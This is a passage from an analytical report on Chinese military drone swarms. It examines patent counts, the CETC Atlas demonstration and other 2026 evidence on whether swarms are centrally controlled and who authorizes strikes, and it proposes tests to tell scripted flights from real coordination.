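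The survey identified 160 live inventions from the PLA or defense-linked bodies. An invention is live if its patent or application has not lapsed or failed. Consensus was the most common form of control, followed by hierarchy. Very few inventions used centralized control, and only two relied on emergent coordination. Commanders who want to know in advance what a swarm will do would be reluctant to use emergent coordination.

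The survey excludes classified defense patents, which probably cover the inventions closest to real weapons. These patents could favor either kind of control, since they might describe munitions that pick their own targets or command software that keeps a headquarters in charge of them. Stewart also did not test whether the 160 inventions would work.

Counting inventions also gives each one the same weight. A method for keeping aircraft evenly spaced and a method for distributing targets would both count as consensus, although only the second affects targeting. The survey is good evidence of what defense researchers were working on in 2023, but it doesn't show that most of them wanted the drones to choose what to attack.

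### Later filings

Inbox.lv's *China Trains AI to Control Weapons Using the Experience of Hawks* gives a newer and much larger count of at least 930 swarm-intelligence patent applications published since the start of 2022 by China's defense companies, military institutes and universities with military ties. The Latvian news site was retelling a Wall Street Journal article, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology dates to January 24, 2026, in *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes* (2026).

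The difference between 160 and 930 does not measure growth, because Stewart counted live inventions, while the newer figure covers published applications, some of which will fail. The periods overlap, so some filings may appear in both counts. "Swarm intelligence" also refers to a family of optimization methods modeled on ants, bees and flocks, so a broad search could pick up software that never controls a drone. The newer figure is not broken down by architecture, so Stewart's remains the better guide to how the designs work, even though it is three years old.

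Inbox.lv reports about 60 similar patents published in the United States, at least ten of them filed by Chinese organizations. Some of that gap must reflect how much the two countries patent rather than how good their swarms are.

According to a 2025 filing reported by the Taipei Times (2025), Beihang University is using DeepSeek, a Chinese large language model, to improve a swarm's decisions when it targets "low, slow, small" threats, the military's term for drones and light aircraft. The largest DeepSeek models need far more computing power than a 450-gram control box can provide. Unless Beihang uses a much smaller version, the model would have to run on the ground or on a mothership, and the swarm would depend on that central node for its most important decisions.

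The Taipei Times also reports that Chinese defense leaders have publicly committed to keeping humans in control of weapons. Beihang's idea could be consistent with that commitment if a person approves the model's choices. A system that acts on those choices directly would be hard to reconcile with it, though a government might well treat shooting down a small drone as less serious than attacking a vehicle with people in it.

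### Why the swarms in use may still be centralized

Chen and Stewart concluded in April 2025 that Chinese swarms were probably centrally coordinated at the time. They found no public evidence that swarm prototypes were fully operational in regular combat units. Consistent with this, Ditter judges that China has largely lagged behind the leading military powers in research on autonomous and semi-autonomous swarms, although its military writings from 2019 to 2024 show an intention to speed up.

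These findings are compatible with a patent record full of consensus designs. Patent law explains part of the difference, because an invention has to be new to be patented. Using one computer to send orders to several aircraft is an old idea, so an engineer who builds a centralized swarm may have little to patent. Coordination over unreliable radio links still has many unsolved problems, and each new solution can be patented. Centralized control could therefore be routine even though few patents describe it.

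Designs also take a long time to reach units that can use them. The National University of Defense Technology published its 21-aircraft flights in 2019. When state television showed the university's 200-drone test in January 2026, the people explaining the system were still researchers. A method first patented in 2022 or 2023 could easily be years from service.

The two findings may even describe the same aircraft. A swarm could keep its formation by consensus while a ground station assigns every target. An analyst who read the patent on its formation control would correctly classify that function as consensus, but would learn little about who has authority over targeting. Watching the operators would show that targeting is centralized.

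Some of the equipment on sale would also help a ground station keep control of a swarm. Hosford mentions a data link with a range of 100 kilometers among the products of China's nominally civilian drone industry, and thinks few civilian customers would need one. A commander could use it to direct drones well beyond the roughly 10 kilometers at which the university's engineers start to call a radio long-range, unless an enemy jammed the link.

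### CETC's launches and the army's quadcopters

CETC's early tests show that it could get many drones into the air. In June 2017, CETC and Tsinghua University flew a swarm of fixed-wing drones. According to a photo caption on the China Aerospace Studies Institute's website, the swarm had 117 drones, a world record for a single fixed-wing swarm.

The record was for the number of aircraft and is little evidence of how they coordinated. At the reporting rate in the earlier radio example, 117 drones would have produced about 187 kilobits per second, almost twice the channel's capacity. To stay within that capacity, the drones may have made some flight decisions themselves, or followed stored routes and reported rarely. CETC could also have used a better radio.

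In the 2020 test, a truck and a helicopter launched the drones, showing that a swarm could take off without a runway and from more than one kind of carrier. A carrier does not have to be the controlling node, so the test does not establish how the swarm was controlled. A 2021 broadcast does not establish this either, because it shows aircraft and screens but not the messages passing between them.

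The army exercises with 40 to 50 quadcopters are closer to ordinary military use than a company's test, and they are small enough for the simplest design to work. Under the same assumptions as before, the quadcopters would send 64 to 80 kilobits of status reports per second, so one ground station could follow them all on a single channel. Because quadcopters can hover, a late order is also less of a problem for them than for fixed-wing aircraft, which have to keep moving. This doesn't prove that a ground station directed them, but exercises of this size don't require a more advanced arrangement.

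### The Atlas demonstration

On March 25, 2026, state television showed what it called the first full-process demonstration of CETC's Atlas system, from reconnaissance to hitting a target. Atlas consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. CCTV+ reports that Swarm-2 first appeared at the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024 and can carry 48 fixed-wing drones. It launches one every three seconds, so a full load takes about two minutes and 20 seconds. The crew can choose the order, for example sending reconnaissance drones first or jamming drones ahead of attack drones.

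The reports differ slightly on who controls the swarm. CCTV+ says a single operator can control up to 96 drones. Army Recognition's *China’s New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational*, relaying the Global Times, gives the same number, the load of two launchers, for one command vehicle. Both could be true if one person in the vehicle controls the drones. The Chinese text on Huanqiu calls the operator a technician, who may only be passing on someone else's orders.

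Huanqiu describes Atlas's architecture in two different ways. It compares the operator to someone holding nearly a hundred kites on one string, which suggests strong central control. A few lines earlier, it says the control algorithm gives each drone a "smart brain", so that the drones can share information and adjust their positions relative to one another. The two descriptions are compatible if the drones handle spacing and collision avoidance while the command vehicle sets the mission. Atlas would then be a layered design, much like the university's 2019 swarm, but the published details don't confirm this.

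The state media account gives little detail on how the target was chosen. Atlas had to pick out the target representing a command vehicle from the three on the range. Engineer Zhang Wei credited the identification to "our drone swarm", but the CCTV+ narration and the text on Huanqiu credit it to the Atlas system, which includes Atlas's own command vehicle. Recognition software in that vehicle could have examined the drones' video and picked the target, in which case identification was centralized even though no human did it.

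The narration and the broadcaster's shot list put events in different orders. In the narration, Atlas identifies the target before launch, which would mean some sensor was already watching the range, perhaps on drones launched earlier. The shot list starts with drones leaving the launcher and reaches Zhang's announcement later. Editors often rearrange footage, so neither sequence is a reliable record of when each step took place.

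Of the five steps in a strike, the account covers detection and identification but leaves out which node performed them. Assignment was hardly tested, because the footage follows one drone to one target. The only sign of authorization is the "we" in Zhang's announcement of the strike, which suggests that the crew started the attack or at least expected it. A screen then showed what the shot list calls the "designated target", but it is unclear whether a person or the software designated it. Nobody tried to cancel the strike.

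Judging by the assigned task, people probably chose the type of target and software then found the matching object. At most, the footage shows that CETC wants viewers to believe that identification no longer needs a person.

Even the evidence for the identification is weak. A system choosing at random among the three possible targets would have picked the right one a third of the time. The engineers also knew where the correct target stood, and a system given its coordinates would have got the same result. Ten correct choices in a row, with the targets moved each time, would be far more convincing, because that would happen by chance only about once in 59,000 attempts.

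The demonstration took place at a test range, with CETC's logo on the launcher and an engineer giving the commentary, although Army Recognition called this kind of warfare "operational" in the title of its article. Neither CCTV+ nor Huanqiu names a PLA unit that has Atlas. Atlas is a more complete system than anything CETC showed in 2017 or 2020, but the demonstration does not contradict what Chen and Stewart wrote a year earlier about line units.

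### Evidence from later in 2026

In a September article that Liang summarizes, CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute warned readers not to be impressed by hundreds of drones flying together, because that is different from being effective in combat. It also claimed that China had "fully mastered" formation changes, path planning and dynamic task allocation for large fixed-wing swarms, and that swarms could support every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to checking the damage.

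A company that sells swarms has an interest in making such claims, so its admissions deserve more weight. The institute called resilience an unsolved problem for swarms of different machines when an enemy blocks their communications. It wrote that work on adapting tactics against an active opponent was still exploratory. It also criticized duplicated projects and hype in the industry, and called for common interfaces and more realistic drills. Task allocation that works on a range without jamming may well fail when an enemy jams the drones' bidding, and CETC says the industry still needs to test for this. None of the institute's five proposed measures of a good swarm concerns how well a person can supervise or stop it.

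The PLA's ordinary units appear in several other reports from the period, though mostly doing something else:

- A video in August, China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026), shows army drones finding and striking an uncrewed boat. The caption does not describe them as a swarm. It calls the boat "unidentified", presumably as part of the drill's scenario, and leaves out how anyone decided that it was a valid target.
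- In October, Feng (2026), in *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment*, described a brigade of the 75th Group Army defending itself against a dense, low-flying swarm. The troops used lasers and microwaves to break up the formation, then interceptor drones and guns. The brigade was practicing against a swarm, not operating one, and drones that serve as targets need only fly toward the guns.
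- Pilots may be further along with crewed aircraft that lead drones. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *9th Aviation Brigade Likely Validates Manned-Unmanned Teaming Combat Methods* reports that combat units began helping to validate such methods as early as 2024. A maintainer linked to the brigade, which is based at Wuhu, claimed that it had supported work on J-20 stealth fighters penetrating defenses together with drones.

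The Wuhu case rests largely on one maintainer's claim, and the institute says only "likely". If the institute is right, the arrangement closest to real service, though still far from a swarm of 96, has a pilot near the drones, which would keep a person available to authorize a strike.

Another state company is working on software that connects different machines. Liang (2026), in *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*, reports that a new version of the Hongshan system is due to appear at the Zhuhai airshow on December 7–13. The first version, shown in 2024, concentrated on coordinated swarm flights. The new one is supposed to direct its own drones and defend against others. It is also supposed to connect drones with uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, roughly the kind of mixed force that CETC's institute considers unfinished. The name "mission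 management system" does not show whether the software runs on one command computer or is spread across the machines.

Purchases would be better evidence than airshows, because they show what the PLA is willing to pay for. CSET has studied 2,857 notices of AI-related defense contract awards from 2023 and 2024. A contract to deliver many Atlas vehicles to a named brigade would be a strong sign that a swarm was moving beyond testing. It would probably not show who approves a strike unless it was published with the technical requirements.

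### Telling a script from coordination

On November 9, 2026, 3,000 drones performed over a park in Changchun for the anniversary of the PLA Air Force, according to China Military Online's *3,000 drones light up night sky to mark 77th anniversary of PLA* (2026). Each drone in a light show can follow its own stored path, so using more than 30 times as many drones as Atlas is supposed to control is not evidence of a more capable swarm.

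Reports on such shows sometimes overstate the drones' autonomy. The China Aerospace Studies Institute page describes a display by the drone maker EHang in which over 1,000 aircraft "coordinate autonomously", staying within 2 centimeters of their positions horizontally. It adds that a drone lands by itself if it can't reach its programmed position, and cites this as a sign that the swarm can decide how to repair itself. But somebody chose those positions beforehand, and landing after a failure is a fixed safety rule. The accuracy is impressive, but the drones could achieve it without exchanging messages.

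To tell the designs apart, observers need to see something unexpected happen during the flight.

| What changes | Stored paths | Ground station plans | Drones coordinate among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone drops out | Its place stays empty | Another fills it after new orders | Another fills it after the drones exchange messages |
| The target moves | The drones go to the old place | They follow if the station sends an update | They follow if one of them sees it and tells the rest |
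| The ground link fails | No visible effect | They keep to their last orders | No visible effect at first |
| The link fails, then a drone drops out | Its place stays empty | Its place stays empty | Another fills it |

After each of the first three changes, two of the designs still look alike on film. Only the last change distinguishes drones that coordinate from both other designs, and even then the engineers could have stored a backup plan for losing that particular drone. An observer would therefore want to choose which drone to remove, without warning the engineers. The university's interference test in January came closest to this, but the reports describe jamming, not a complete loss of the link.

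A test like this would show how the drones divide up their work, but not who authorized an attack. Video of the Atlas drone's dive could have missed an operator pressing a button beforehand, or included a shot of a person at a console even though no one pressed anything. An outside analyst would need the timestamped record of messages between the command vehicle and the attacking drone, and the rule the drone follows when no message comes.
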